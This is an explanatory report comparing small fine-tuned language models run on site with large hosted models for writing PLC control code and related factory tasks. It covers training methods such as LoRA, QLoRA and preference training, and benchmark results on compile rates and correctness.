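# Small fine-tuned language models in industrial automation compared with large general models: cost, energy and reliability

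## What language models do in a factory, and what small and large mean

A language model is a computer program that continues text. After training on large amounts of writing and code, it can write a program from a specification, or suggest a repair from an alarm message and a page of the manual. Automation engineers began trying such models on factory work around 2023. The control equipment makers Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R now offer chat assistants inside the software that engineers use to program machines.

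A company can get this kind of help in two ways. It can pay a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to a large general model, which runs in a data centre and answers over the network. Or it can download a much smaller model, train it further on examples of one job (fine-tuning), and run it on a computer in the plant. The large model is usually more accurate, at least before any tuning. The small one keeps the plant's data on site, works when the internet connection fails, and may use less energy and cost less per answer. How much accuracy a plant loses with the small model, and how much it saves, depends on the job, the hardware and the large model chosen for comparison.

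### The layers of a plant

Engineers build a plant's control system in layers. The bottom layer contains sensors, which measure position, temperature or pressure, and actuators, the valves, motors and switches that act on the process. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a control loop in which a sensor sends a measurement to a controller, the controller works out a correction from the measurement and a target value (the set point), and an actuator carries out the correction. In a factory the controller is typically a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a rugged industrial computer with wiring for sensors and machines.

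A PLC runs the same program over and over. In each pass, called a scan or cycle, it reads its inputs, runs the program and sets its outputs. Siemens' *Zyklus- und Reaktionszeiten* (2023), the manual for one common controller family, gives an example in which a pass takes 7 to 12 milliseconds. The default limit for a pass is 150 milliseconds. If a pass overruns the limit, the controller calls an error routine, or stops if the engineer has not written one. A second overrun in the same pass stops the controller even if the routine is in place.

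The repetition makes these programs easy to get subtly wrong. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-bit shift register, in which each bit's value moves to the next bit on a signal. A correct program updates the last bit first, so that each value is copied before it is overwritten. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a program that updates the first bit first, so the new value passes through all four bits in a single scan. If the register holds 1111 and a 0 comes in, the result should be 0111, but this program produces 0000. The program compiles, and a reset two scans later hides the mistake.

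Supervisory systems sit above the PLCs. They collect readings from the controllers (every 5 or 60 seconds in one of NIST's examples), show them to operators on screens, store them, and send new set points down. Engineers write the PLC programs on ordinary workstations and load them onto the controllers. Plants with dangerous processes often have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, which brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. Designers often keep it independent so that a fault in the ordinary controls cannot disable it.

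### Where the models sit

Most of the published work is about writing control code in the engineering office. The code is usually in Structured Text, a text programming language for PLCs that is defined by the IEC 61131-3 standard and varies by vendor. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) presents an assistant built for a demonstration machine that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs. Its four levels of access let it chat, write code, send the code to the vendor's compiler, and load the result onto the PLC. The engineer starts each compilation and confirms each deployment. In the paper's sample dialogue, an engineer asks whether blue discs are available, learns that the machine has no magazine, sensor or sorting path for them, and then asks for a sequence that the machine can run. The dialogue illustrates how the assistant is meant to work on one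 machine, and Kersting and Benndorf still plan a measured evaluation.

A second use is proposing commands while the plant runs. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a dissertation from Stuttgart, describes prototypes that place a digital twin between the model and the machine. The twin is software that mirrors the machine's current state and offers a set of functions that other programs can call. The model receives the state and the user's request as text and returns a command in a fixed format, and the twin's interface passes it to the equipment. The prototypes depend on an accurate twin and still need people to step in where safety is at stake.

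Fault diagnosis and answering questions from manuals need less access to the machine. The model receives alarm lists, maintenance logs or pages of documentation, and a technician reads its answer and decides what to do.

In all of these uses the model stays above the fast control loop, partly because it is too slow. A model produces its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At a hundred tokens a second, for example, one token takes 10 milliseconds, about as long as the PLC in Siemens' example needs for a whole pass, and a useful answer runs to dozens or hundreds of tokens. Another reason is that the same question can get different answers, because most software that runs language models picks each token with some randomness. NIST notes that some control systems need reliable, deterministic responses.

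Using a model to write code avoids the timing problem. Once an engineer has loaded the program, the PLC runs it without the model, so it doesn't matter whether the model took two seconds or forty to write it. But the PLC repeats any mistake in the program a hundred times a second. Commands during operation are harder because the machine may be waiting for the model's answer.

### Parameters, weights and tokens

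A model consists of a fixed procedure for a calculation and a long list of numbers called parameters. Nearly all parameters are weights, which determine how strongly one part of the calculation influences the next, and people use the terms "parameters" and "weights" almost interchangeably. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same unless someone trains the model again.

To run a model, a computer splits the input into tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end. Some models write reasoning tokens, which are intermediate work, before the answer. This often helps with hard problems but always takes extra time and energy.

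A larger model therefore needs more memory to hold its weights and more calculation for each token. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, and at four bits the same model takes up 13.5 gigabytes.

Mixture-of-experts models, a common design, use only some of their parameters for each token. The number of active parameters largely determines a model's speed and power draw, while the total determines how much memory it needs. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion parameters, of which about 12.9 billion are active for each token, according to *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study of how well models run on local machines.

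### What counts as small

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. A common rule of thumb puts it at 40 billion parameters. Saad-Falcon and colleagues set it at 20 billion active parameters and reserve the word "frontier" for models with at least 100 billion. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user fast enough to be practical. In 2025 they were comfortable calling most models below 10 billion parameters small.

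The definitions lead to different classifications of some models that a plant might install. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion parameters, so it is large under the 40-billion rule. The Stanford study counts it as local because no more than 20 billion of those parameters are active and a four-bit version fits in the 128 gigabytes of memory on a well-equipped Apple desktop. A model with 27 billion parameters, all of them active, is small under the 40-billion rule but too large to count as local in the Stanford study.

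Defining a small model by the device that can run it shows what a plant must buy. However, the definition shifts as hardware improves, and a consumer laptop is the wrong standard for a factory that can afford a workstation. In this report, a small model is a language model that can run on one workstation or edge device (a computer at or near the machine it serves), which in practice means up to about 30 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B can run on one workstation but exceeds that parameter limit, so it is best to give its size whenever it is mentioned.

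A large general model is a general-purpose model that a provider runs and the plant reaches over the network. It is usually far larger than a small fine-tuned model, but who runs it matters more here than its parameter count, which providers seldom publish for their best models.

### The options a plant has

Once a plant has chosen a task, it has five realistic ways to set up a model for it.

1. A large general model with a plain prompt. The engineer describes the task, perhaps with a few worked examples, and sends it off.
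2. A large general model with retrieval. Software first searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the model's input. Kersting and Benndorf search four collections separately: function libraries, specification rules, general background, and the plant's own signal lists, labels and programs. With a hosted model, those passages leave the site with each request.
3. An untuned small model, which the plant downloads and runs as published.
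4. A tuned small model, which the plant, or someone it hires, has trained further on examples of the task.
5. A tuned small model with retrieval.

The list is not exhaustive. Retrieval works with any model run on site. The earlier system from Kersting's group, *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (2025), used retrieval to write code for Mitsubishi controllers without sending proprietary code to a cloud provider.

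Prompting a model without extra training is the simplest approach to try, and it works well for some jobs. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (Fares, 2026) reports an experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta that is too large to count as small in this report but that a company can run itself. Without extra training, the model edited programs in RAPID, the language of ABB's robots. It changed the arguments of a movement routine correctly in more than 99% of cases and added an offset correctly in about 92%. Reversing a whole routine was harder, with 84% correct from English prompts and 77% from German ones. Fine-tuning therefore has much more room to improve reversals than argument changes, where almost no errors remain.

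Fine-tuning also needs examples, which are scarce. Fares points out that plant data usually belong to customers who keep them private, that they come as wiring plans, schedules and code in inconsistent formats, and that smaller firms lack the staff to turn them into training sets. Retrieval requires less, since a plant already owns its documents, but those documents can be incomplete. Kersting and Benndorf found that signal lists and labels did not capture the physical layout of their sorting machine, so they had to explain in words where the magazines stood and which way the belt ran.

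### Comparing them fairly

A large general model with a plain prompt and a tuned small model with retrieval differ in model, tuning and access to documents. If the small model performs better, the comparison can't show which difference was responsible, and the large model might have come out ahead with the same documents. A fair comparison changes one thing at a time. Testing the same small model before and after tuning measures the effect of tuning, and giving the small and large models the same prompt and documents measures the effect of size.

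The benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, CycleBench, shows how much this matters. It has 301 Structured Text tasks, and a program passes only if its outputs match those of a reference program after every scan. Chen and colleagues ran eight models on it in September 2026, without tuning any of them. They gave each model a plain prompt, and then ran it inside CycleGen, a procedure in which the model writes five candidate programs, gets one chance to repair each one that the compiler rejects, and has software choose among them with tests that the model wrote beforehand. For three of the models the share of tasks passed was:

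| Model | Plain prompt | Inside CycleGen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (hosted) | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o (hosted) | 72.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (small, run locally) | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The small model trails GPT-5.5 by almost 15 points when both get plain prompts, and by four when both use the same procedure. Comparing the small model inside CycleGen with GPT-4o on a plain prompt would put the small model ten points ahead. The scores would be correct, but only the small model would be using CycleGen.

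The table does not fully isolate the effect of size either. Chen and colleagues switched reasoning off for the local model and left the hosted ones on their default settings. They also scored only one program per task for each model and procedure, so we cannot tell from the figures how much results would vary between runs.

The result depends as much on the choice of large model as on the choice of procedure. On plain prompts, the small model scores three points below GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which is a fifth of its gap to GPT-5.5. A result should therefore include the large model's name and the date of the test, because providers can change the model behind a name. Chen and colleagues warn that the hosted names in their study identify a service and not a fixed version.

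Saad-Falcon and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 as their frontier models. For everyday chat questions, however, they compared answers with those of a fourth model, Qwen3-235B, so "as good as a frontier model" in that part of the study means as good as Qwen3-235B.

As of December 2026, the strongest hosted models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Neither is among the eight models in CycleBench, so its 84.4% result for GPT-5.5 probably understates how well the best models available to a plant today would perform.

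## How a small model is trained for an industrial task

To tune a small model, a plant chooses a published model, gathers examples of the task, trains the model on them, and tests it on cases kept out of training. It repeats some of these steps when the equipment or the vendor's software changes. Training has become fairly routine. Most of the work, and much of what can go wrong, is in the examples.

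### Choosing a base model

Training starts with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that others can download, run and retrain them under a licence. Meta releases Llama 3.1 under its own licence, while Alibaba releases Qwen2.5-7B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

Industrial studies mostly start from models of 7 to 16 billion parameters, and the choice of model within that range affects accuracy. In *Retrieval-Augmented Fine-Tuning With Preference Optimization For Visual Program Generation* (2025), Kang, Cho and colleagues from the Korean university POSTECH and the car-parts maker Hyundai Mobis trained two base models in the same way to write ladder diagrams, a graphical PLC language that resembles relay wiring. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the engineers' programs exactly in 67.2% of test cases, and the tuned Qwen2.5 7B in 61.8%. Once the training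 examples exist, trying two or three base models costs little.

### Finding examples

Each training example pairs a request with a good answer. Public code is plentiful for Python, but Chen and colleagues found only 591 candidate Structured Text programs through six public routes, and kept 305.

Training data is scarce partly because of secrecy. Kang and colleagues, for example, could publish only an anonymised part of their own data. Differences between vendors' dialects split the small supply further. A timer written for Siemens' software will not compile on a Mitsubishi Electric controller, as *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* points out, so a Siemens archive is of limited use to a Mitsubishi plant.

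A company can build training examples from its own archive of programs. Kang and colleagues exported ladder diagrams from real production, divided them into units that each do one job, and had an experienced PLC programmer write an instruction for each unit, which produced 14,124 examples. *LLM4SFC* (Glick, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025), a Bosch study of flowchart-like PLC programs called sequential function charts, used GPT-4o to write the descriptions, which saved the programmer's time. Because such programs are scarce, the team also hid random parts of each chart and trained the model to fill them in, which gave more than one exercise per chart.

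Examples for training a model to suggest machine commands can be collected by operating the machine. Xia collected a fixed dataset this way and tuned models on it, reasoning that a fixed dataset suits a machine built to repeat one process. Such recordings mostly show normal operation, but a model that suggests commands is most useful when something unexpected happens.

Where there is no archive, a larger model can write the examples and software can throw out the bad ones. Riaz (2026), in *Creating a Code Assistance Tool Using Low Computational Resources*, a Bologna thesis on a problem set by the packaging-machine maker Coesia, describes a pipeline of this kind:

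1. GPT-4 writes a Structured Text program for a given problem.
2. TwinCAT, Beckhoff's engineering software, compiles it. If that fails, the errors go back to the model for another attempt.
3. A test framework runs the program against automatically generated test cases.
4. The pipeline plants deliberate faults in the program to see whether the tests catch them.

The last step matters because a test that every program passes filters out nothing. The choice of compiler also matters, because free checkers for Structured Text do not keep up with the vendors' dialects, as Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *AutoPLC*. They connected their system to Siemens' own software instead.

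Training data can sometimes be made without a large model. *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to turn ladder diagrams into sequential function charts, which is hard to automate. The reverse conversion is easy, so the researchers generated random charts and converted them to ladder diagrams to get matched pairs for training. The charts had no actions, inputs or outputs, and the researchers say real industrial data would train a model better.

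A small model trained on a larger model's programs still depends on the larger model. Filtering only removes programs, so a function block that GPT-4 can't use will be missing from the training set. If the only filter is a compiler, programs that compile but do the wrong thing stay in the set, and the small model learns to imitate them. The finished model runs without the larger one, but the plant will need the larger one again to generate the next set of examples.

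A larger training set does not always produce a better model. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, trained chat models on many public datasets and found that a model trained on 9,000 examples outperformed one trained on 450,000. Their task was general conversation, but the result suggests that a plant should check its examples before adding more.

### What training does to the weights

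The basic method is supervised fine-tuning. The computer gives the model a request *x* and the correct answer *y*, and checks at each position in the answer how much probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss adds up the shortfalls:

loss = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the *t*-th token of the answer, and the sum covers only the answer's tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. After each batch of examples, the computer shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss.

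The request appears in the formula only as context. Its tokens add nothing to the loss, because the engineer will always supply the request when the model is in use. Counting them would train the model partly to imitate engineers' questions.

The loss formula weights every token equally, so a word in a comment counts as much as the operator that determines whether a guard door must be closed. A low loss therefore shows only that the model writes programs that look like the examples, and a separate test is needed to check that they work.

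### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. It needs far more memory than running the model because the computer must also store, for each weight, the direction of the next change and a record of recent changes. Dettmers and colleagues report that fully fine-tuning a model with 65 billion parameters takes more than 780 gigabytes. That is 12 bytes per weight, six times the space the weights take up at 16 bits each.

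LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a Microsoft study, left the original weights untouched and trained a small correction to them. A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. For each chosen matrix W, LoRA uses

W' = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training changes 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Multiplied together, B and A give a full table of 4,096 by 4,096 that the computer can add to W. The correction can alter the calculation in only 16 independent directions, and LoRA rests on the hypothesis that adapting to one task needs only a few. B starts out filled with zeros, so the first training step begins from exactly the base model.

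After training, the plant can add the correction BA to the original weights W, and the tuned model then runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, it can keep the correction, called an adapter, as a separate file. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the storage needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A plant could keep one base model in memory and switch between an adapter for controller code and another for alarm messages.

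QLoRA goes further by storing the frozen base model in four bits per weight during training. The computer converts each part back to 16 bits when needed and trains the adapters at 16 bits. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Dettmers and colleagues measured about 5 gigabytes of memory for the base and 26 megabytes for the adapters. In their tests, QLoRA matched 16-bit training, provided that they put adapters on all the model's main layers.

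The three methods compare as follows for a model with 65 billion parameters. The LoRA figure includes only the weights, stored at 16 bits, so it is a minimum.

| Method | What training changes | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | More than 780 GB |
| LoRA | Small added matrices | At least 130 GB |
| QLoRA | Small added matrices, on a four-bit base | Less than 48 GB |

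Full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model would take about 168 gigabytes of memory at 12 bytes per weight, which is more than most single workstations have. With LoRA, one or two professional graphics cards are enough to fine-tune the same model.

Whether LoRA is less accurate than full fine-tuning depends on how much the model has to learn and where the adapters are attached. *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the American AI company Thinking Machines, found no difference between the two methods on small and medium-sized datasets. LoRA did worse when the dataset was too large for the adapters to absorb, and when the researchers attached adapters only to the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another.

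The energy-sector model in *Towards EnergyGPT* (Chebbi and Kolade, 2025) met both of these unfavourable conditions. Chebbi and Kolade trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 730,000 pairs of passages from scientific papers and other texts, once in full and once with LoRA on the attention layers alone, which trained 0.13% as many parameters. On held-out text, the loss per token was 0.72 after full fine-tuning and 0.759 after LoRA, which means the fully tuned model typically gave the correct token a probability of 49% and the LoRA model 47%. Full fine-tuning took about six days on four data-centre processors.

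A plant with a few thousand examples is much closer to the conditions in which LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. But LoRA can still make a model worse, as it did when Xia used it on machine-operation data. Even so, tuned smaller models did not necessarily do worse than large ones on the same task.

### Learning from a compiler

Supervised fine-tuning needs correct programs, but a compiler can only accept or reject programs, not write them. Haag, Fuchs and two colleagues at Siemens showed how to train a model on that feedback in *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback* (October 2024). They used LoRA to fine-tune Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, on two graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory in total.

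They began with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 translated Python exercises into Structured Text, and the researchers trained on 1,000 of these translations plus 300 programs from OSCAT, a public library of PLC functions. Then came nine rounds of preference training. In each round:

1. The model wrote 15 programs for each request.
2. RuSTy, an open-source compiler for Structured Text, tried to compile them. Any program that failed counted as worse.
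3. GPT-3.5 read the programs that compiled and marked each as right or wrong for the request. Those it marked right counted as better, and the rest joined the worse group.
4. The researchers paired every better program with every worse one and trained on the pairs.

If six of the 15 programs compile and GPT-3.5 approves four of the six, each of those four is paired as the better program with each of the other eleven, which makes 44 pairs. No one had to write a correct answer. But when none of the 15 programs compiled, GPT-3.5 labelled all of them, so a program that didn't compile could be the better one in a pair.

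The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a request *x* with a better answer *b* and a worse answer *w*, the loss is

loss = − log σ( β log( P(b | x) / P₀(b | x) ) − β log( P(w | x) / P₀(w | x) ) )

P is the model in training and P₀ is a frozen copy from before training. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become during training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero gives 0.5. The loss therefore falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

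At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose after some training the better program is twice as likely and the worse one half as likely. With β set to 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss drops to 0.22. This pair's pull on the weights also drops, from 0.5 to 0.2, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting a model can degenerate. The constant β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. A larger β means that a smaller change satisfies the formula.

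About 70% of the tuned model's programs compiled, compared with about 7% for the original Phi-3 and 40% for GPT-3.5, the only hosted model in the comparison. About 39% of the tuned model's programs both compiled and were rated by GPT-4 as meeting the request, which is a little over half of those that compiled.

These figures need some discounting. RuSTy is not a compiler from any of the large controller vendors. The researchers did not run the programs, and they allowed GPT-4, which served as the judge, to tolerate minor mistakes. They did not test GPT-4 as a competitor, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model in October 2024. The study does show that a yes-or-no signal from a compiler can teach a small model the syntax of a language it barely knew. Newer base models need less of this training. The untuned Qwen3.6-27B passed almost 70% of CycleBench with a plain prompt, which is a harder standard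 than compiling.

Later work changed what judges the model's output, the training method, or both. In *MetaIndux-PLC*, a 2025 study from Beihang University in China, Ren, Wang and colleagues also improved a model over repeated rounds, aiming at complex motion control. They first built a dataset of industrial control code, because no open one existed, and then used control logic to guide the repeated fine-tuning. They report clear gains in performance and reliability in real engineering environments.

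Kang and colleagues made the worse programs for preference training by deleting about a tenth of the elements of a correct ladder diagram. They did this ten times with different random choices and kept the damaged version closest to the original, which taught the model to avoid near misses. Exact matches rose from 63.8% to 67.2%. Supervised training on the same additional examples reached 65.2%, so the preference method itself accounts for about two points of the gain.

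Elsewhere, reinforcement learning has taken over much of this role. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes training a model on pass-or-fail scores from an automatic checker. *VeriReason* (2025) applied the idea to Verilog, a language for designing chips. The model writes a group of programs for one specification, a test bench scores them, and training makes the programs that beat the group's average more likely. The score depends on whether a program passes the tests, whereas Haag and colleagues' procedure checks whether it compiles. Thinking Machines found that even the smallest possible LoRA adapter is enough for this kind of training, since a pass or fail carries very little information per answer.

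*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and accepts a program only when logged checks of the specification, the compilation and the behaviour on a running controller all succeed. On average, seven models passed 72.6% of the 117 tasks. A plant with a compiler and a test rig can use them to train a model, check its output, or both.

### Testing on cases kept out of training

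A model can lower its training loss by memorising the examples, which doesn't help it handle new requests. The standard way to detect this is to keep some examples out of training and measure the loss on those as well. Chebbi and Kolade held back 2% of their data, about 15,000 pairs, and measured the loss on them every 200 steps. When the held-out loss began to rise while the training loss kept falling, they stopped training and used the version with the lowest held-out loss.

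After that choice, the held-out set can no longer give a fair final score, because the chosen version is the one that happened to suit that set. The final test needs a third set that was not used for any decision. Kang and colleagues divided their programs into 13,124 for training, 500 for such choices and 500 for the final test.

The programs were divided at random into training and test sets, which is normal practice. But engineers reuse the same subroutines, so a random test set will contain programs that closely resemble the training ones. The score then predicts how the model will do on more work of the same kind from the same plants. To predict how it will do on a new production line, it is better to hold back a whole line or project for testing. If a large model wrote the training requests, the test should also include requests written by engineers, because otherwise it measures only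 how well the small model handles requests written by the large one.

### When the plant changes

A fine-tuned model stops learning when training ends. A new controller family, a new compiler version or a rewritten library of function blocks can make some of what it learned wrong, and the model will keep producing outdated output without warning.

Retraining costs less than the first round if the plant has kept its examples, filter and held-out test, because it can reuse all three. The adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so the plant must train a new one if it moves to a newer base model. After a vendor's update, the plant can run every stored example through the new compiler, discard or repair those that fail, add examples of the new features, and train again. It should then run the old test cases as well as the new ones, because retraining can make a model worse at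 tasks it used to do well.

### Fine-tuning or retrieval

Retrieval handles many changes without any training. If the plant replaces a manual or a signal list in the document collection, the next request uses the new version. Glick and colleagues argue for combining the two methods for this reason, with fine-tuning to teach the conventions of the charts and retrieval to supply similar examples with each request.

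Fine-tuning mainly teaches a model habits. A 7-billion-parameter model tuned for the Structured Text of Mikrodev controllers, published as *stcoder qwen25 7b gguf*, learned to leave out the usual program wrappers and to write times as whole milliseconds. These habits apply to every program, so explaining them in each prompt would be wasteful. According to the model card, 93.3% of the tuned model's replies followed the dialect, against 13.3% for the untuned base, which would match 14 and 2 replies out of 15. Code in the correct dialect can still contain the wrong control logic, according to the same card.

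Kang and colleagues measured both methods on the same 500 ladder diagrams. The share of exact matches, with the diagrams written as XML, was:

| Model and method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, untuned, with retrieved examples | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned, with one retrieved example | 62.8% |
| The same, plus preference training | 65.2% |

The tuned small model beat a model almost nine times its size, but only by 28 programs out of 500, and the larger model was a four-bit version. The second and third rows give a more useful comparison because the model stays the same, and adding one similar program to the prompt raised the score by eight points over tuning alone. The large model needed retrieval. With one fixed example instead of relevant ones, it got almost nothing right, because the address assignments in these diagrams follow local rules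 that no public text contains. Its results were best with five retrieved examples and got worse with more.

Retrieval alone is enough when the model already handles the form of the answer and lacks only facts. The clearest examples are answering questions about manuals and writing standard Structured Text code that has to use the plant's own signal names. A plant that has documents but no worked examples can use retrieval but not fine-tuning. Fine-tuning becomes worthwhile when the model keeps making the same errors of form with the right documents in the prompt, when local rules apply to every answer, or when the prompt has grown so long that a small model on site answers too slowly. A plant can find out whether it needs fine-tuning by running retrieval first and sorting the failures, which it can then correct and use as its first training examples.

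## Accuracy in writing controller code

Most tests of small models tuned for controller code report a compile rate, the share of generated programs that the vendor's compiler accepts. The most informative of them is *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, a 2025 study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA and Mitsubishi Electric. The study tested tuning and retrieval separately and together, and gave two large general models the same requests. Programs from the tuned small model compiled about as often as those from GPT-5. A program that compiles may still not run a machine correctly, and most of the evidence on correctness comes from tests of other models.

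### Eight configurations on one vendor's dialect

The task was to write Structured Text for Mitsubishi Electric's iQ-R controllers, which engineers program in the company's GX Works3 software. General models often get this dialect wrong. Engineers define variables in a separate label editor, not in the program, and the function blocks follow naming rules that no other vendor uses. For example, a P at the end of an instruction's name means the instruction acts only at the moment a signal switches on.

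The small model was DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite, an open model with 16 billion parameters. No training set existed for the dialect, so the researchers had GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, write one using material retrieved from Mitsubishi's documentation. To vary the requests, they had GPT-4.1 imitate a casual programmer, an electrician who uses trade jargon and a control engineer who gives exact specifications. Software then kept only the programs that compiled in GX Works3, used every function block they declared, and contained no forbidden or single-letter names. Quantisation shrank the tuned model to about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop.

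The researchers generated 100 test requests, and each configuration wrote one program per request. When the compiler rejected a program, the model received the error messages and could try again up to twice. A program that declared a function block but never used it counted as a failure even if it compiled. Each first-attempt figure below is the final rate minus the share of programs that needed a repair.

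| Model and method | Compiled at first attempt | Compiled after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieval | 73% | 87% |
| Tuned DeepSeek with retrieval | 59% | 86% |
| Tuned DeepSeek | 51% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 with retrieval | 50% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33% | 38% |
| Untuned DeepSeek with retrieval | 13% | 25% |
| Untuned DeepSeek | 6% | 23% |

Tuning improved the small model far more than retrieval did, raising its compile rate from 23% to 73% without retrieval and from 25% to 86% with it. Retrieval added only 2 points to the untuned small model's compile rate, but 35 points to GPT-4.1's and 31 to GPT-5's.

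One likely reason is that a small model makes less use of long, unfamiliar documents in its input. In *DSL-Bench*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on specialised programming languages and found a similar pattern. In the five languages where they combined retrieval with repair, larger models gained more from the combination, with a correlation of 0.76 between the gain and the logarithm of the parameter count. Structured Text was not among the five. Another, simpler explanation for the Mitsubishi result is that the researchers had to shorten the small model's instructions to keep its answers under a minute, so it worked with less guidance than the GPT models.

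### How far to trust the 86%

The researchers call the tuned model with retrieval the best performer, although GPT-5 with retrieval compiled one program more. On 100 requests that difference is too small to rank them, since a system with a true rate of 80% or 90% could easily score 86. The gap was wider on the first attempt, when GPT-5 produced 73 programs that compiled and the tuned model 59. The repair loop then closed almost all of that gap, which is useful for a plant that has the compiler available. GPT-5 also ran at its low reasoning setting.

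The test gave the tuned model an important advantage because the researchers scored programs by nearly the same rules they had used to filter its training data. Programs had to compile in GX Works3 and use the blocks they declared. The small model had therefore learned from hundreds or thousands of examples that met these rules, while the GPT models learned about them only from their instructions. This probably explains how the small model overtook GPT-4.1, which had written its training programs, since the filter had removed GPT-4.1's failures.

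The researchers also do not report who or what wrote the 100 test requests, or whether they kept them apart from the training requests. If the GPT-4.1 pipeline generated both, some test requests may closely resemble training examples, which would help only the tuned configurations. A few near-duplicates could not explain the tuned models' gain of 50 points or more over the untuned models, but they might explain the tie with GPT-5.

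For a plant that wants to work offline, the 73% figure is more relevant than the 86%, because every retrieval run in the study used an OpenAI embedding model in the cloud. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and retrieval software finds relevant passages by looking for similar lists. Even in the runs with the local model, each request went to an outside service first. A plant could run an open embedding model on site instead and might lose little accuracy, but the study did not include one.

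The people who used the system preferred the large GPT model, and their judgement is harder to set aside. The GPT model explained its code, answered in plain text when they wanted no code, and wrote longer, better-structured programs. The tuned model often produced incoherent logic, called functions wrongly, and filled programs with useless items such as empty arrays, which the compiler accepts. It had also lost the ability to explain its code, because its training examples contained little but code. The researchers require a qualified engineer to review every program before it reaches a controller, and unexplained code takes longer to review.

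The tuned model's programs were also shorter, which may have helped its score. In the CycleBench test by Chen and colleagues, 91% of programs compiled on tasks whose reference solution has at most 20 lines, compared with 73% on tasks where it has more than 80. A program that omits functions the engineer wanted also has less code that could fail to compile.

### From compiling to working

Chen and colleagues measured how much a compile rate overstates correctness. They ran eight models with a plain prompt and in adapted versions of three published workflows that return compiler errors to the model. Of the 9,632 resulting programs, 84% compiled and 72% gave the right outputs after every scan. This gap appeared in every combination of model and method, including those in which more than 99% of programs compiled.

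Compiler feedback can widen the gap between the share of programs that compile and the share that work. One of the workflows, LLM4PLC, raised the average compile rate from 84.9% to 90.5%, but the share of working programs barely changed, at 74.4% compared with 74.6%. The small model in the test, an untuned Qwen3.6-27B, gained more. Its compile rate rose by 12 percentage points and its share of working programs by six, so about half of the extra programs that compiled also worked.

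A compiler can't detect most of the remaining mistakes. An engineer sorted 157 programs written by five hosted models, all of which compiled and ran but behaved wrongly. The main fault was in how the program updated its outputs in 27% of them, in arithmetic or the handling of limit values in 22%, and in timing or the order of calls in 16%. In one case, a motion sensor switches on a light through a timer that keeps it lit for a while afterwards. The program calls the timer before passing it the new sensor reading, so the timer uses the reading from the previous scan and the light comes on one scan late.

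Nobody would notice a light that is a few milliseconds late, but the same mistake could matter in a program that coordinates a clamp and a drill. Such faults are also easy to miss in testing, because in 98 of the 157 cases the program's outputs were correct again by the last scan. An engineer who checked only the final state would have passed those programs.

With plain prompts, the share of working programs fell from 87% for the shortest tasks to 49% for the longest. The median reference program in CycleBench has 29 lines, with two inputs and two outputs, so the overall scores mostly reflect performance on small building blocks. The programs are also public, so some models may have seen them in training.

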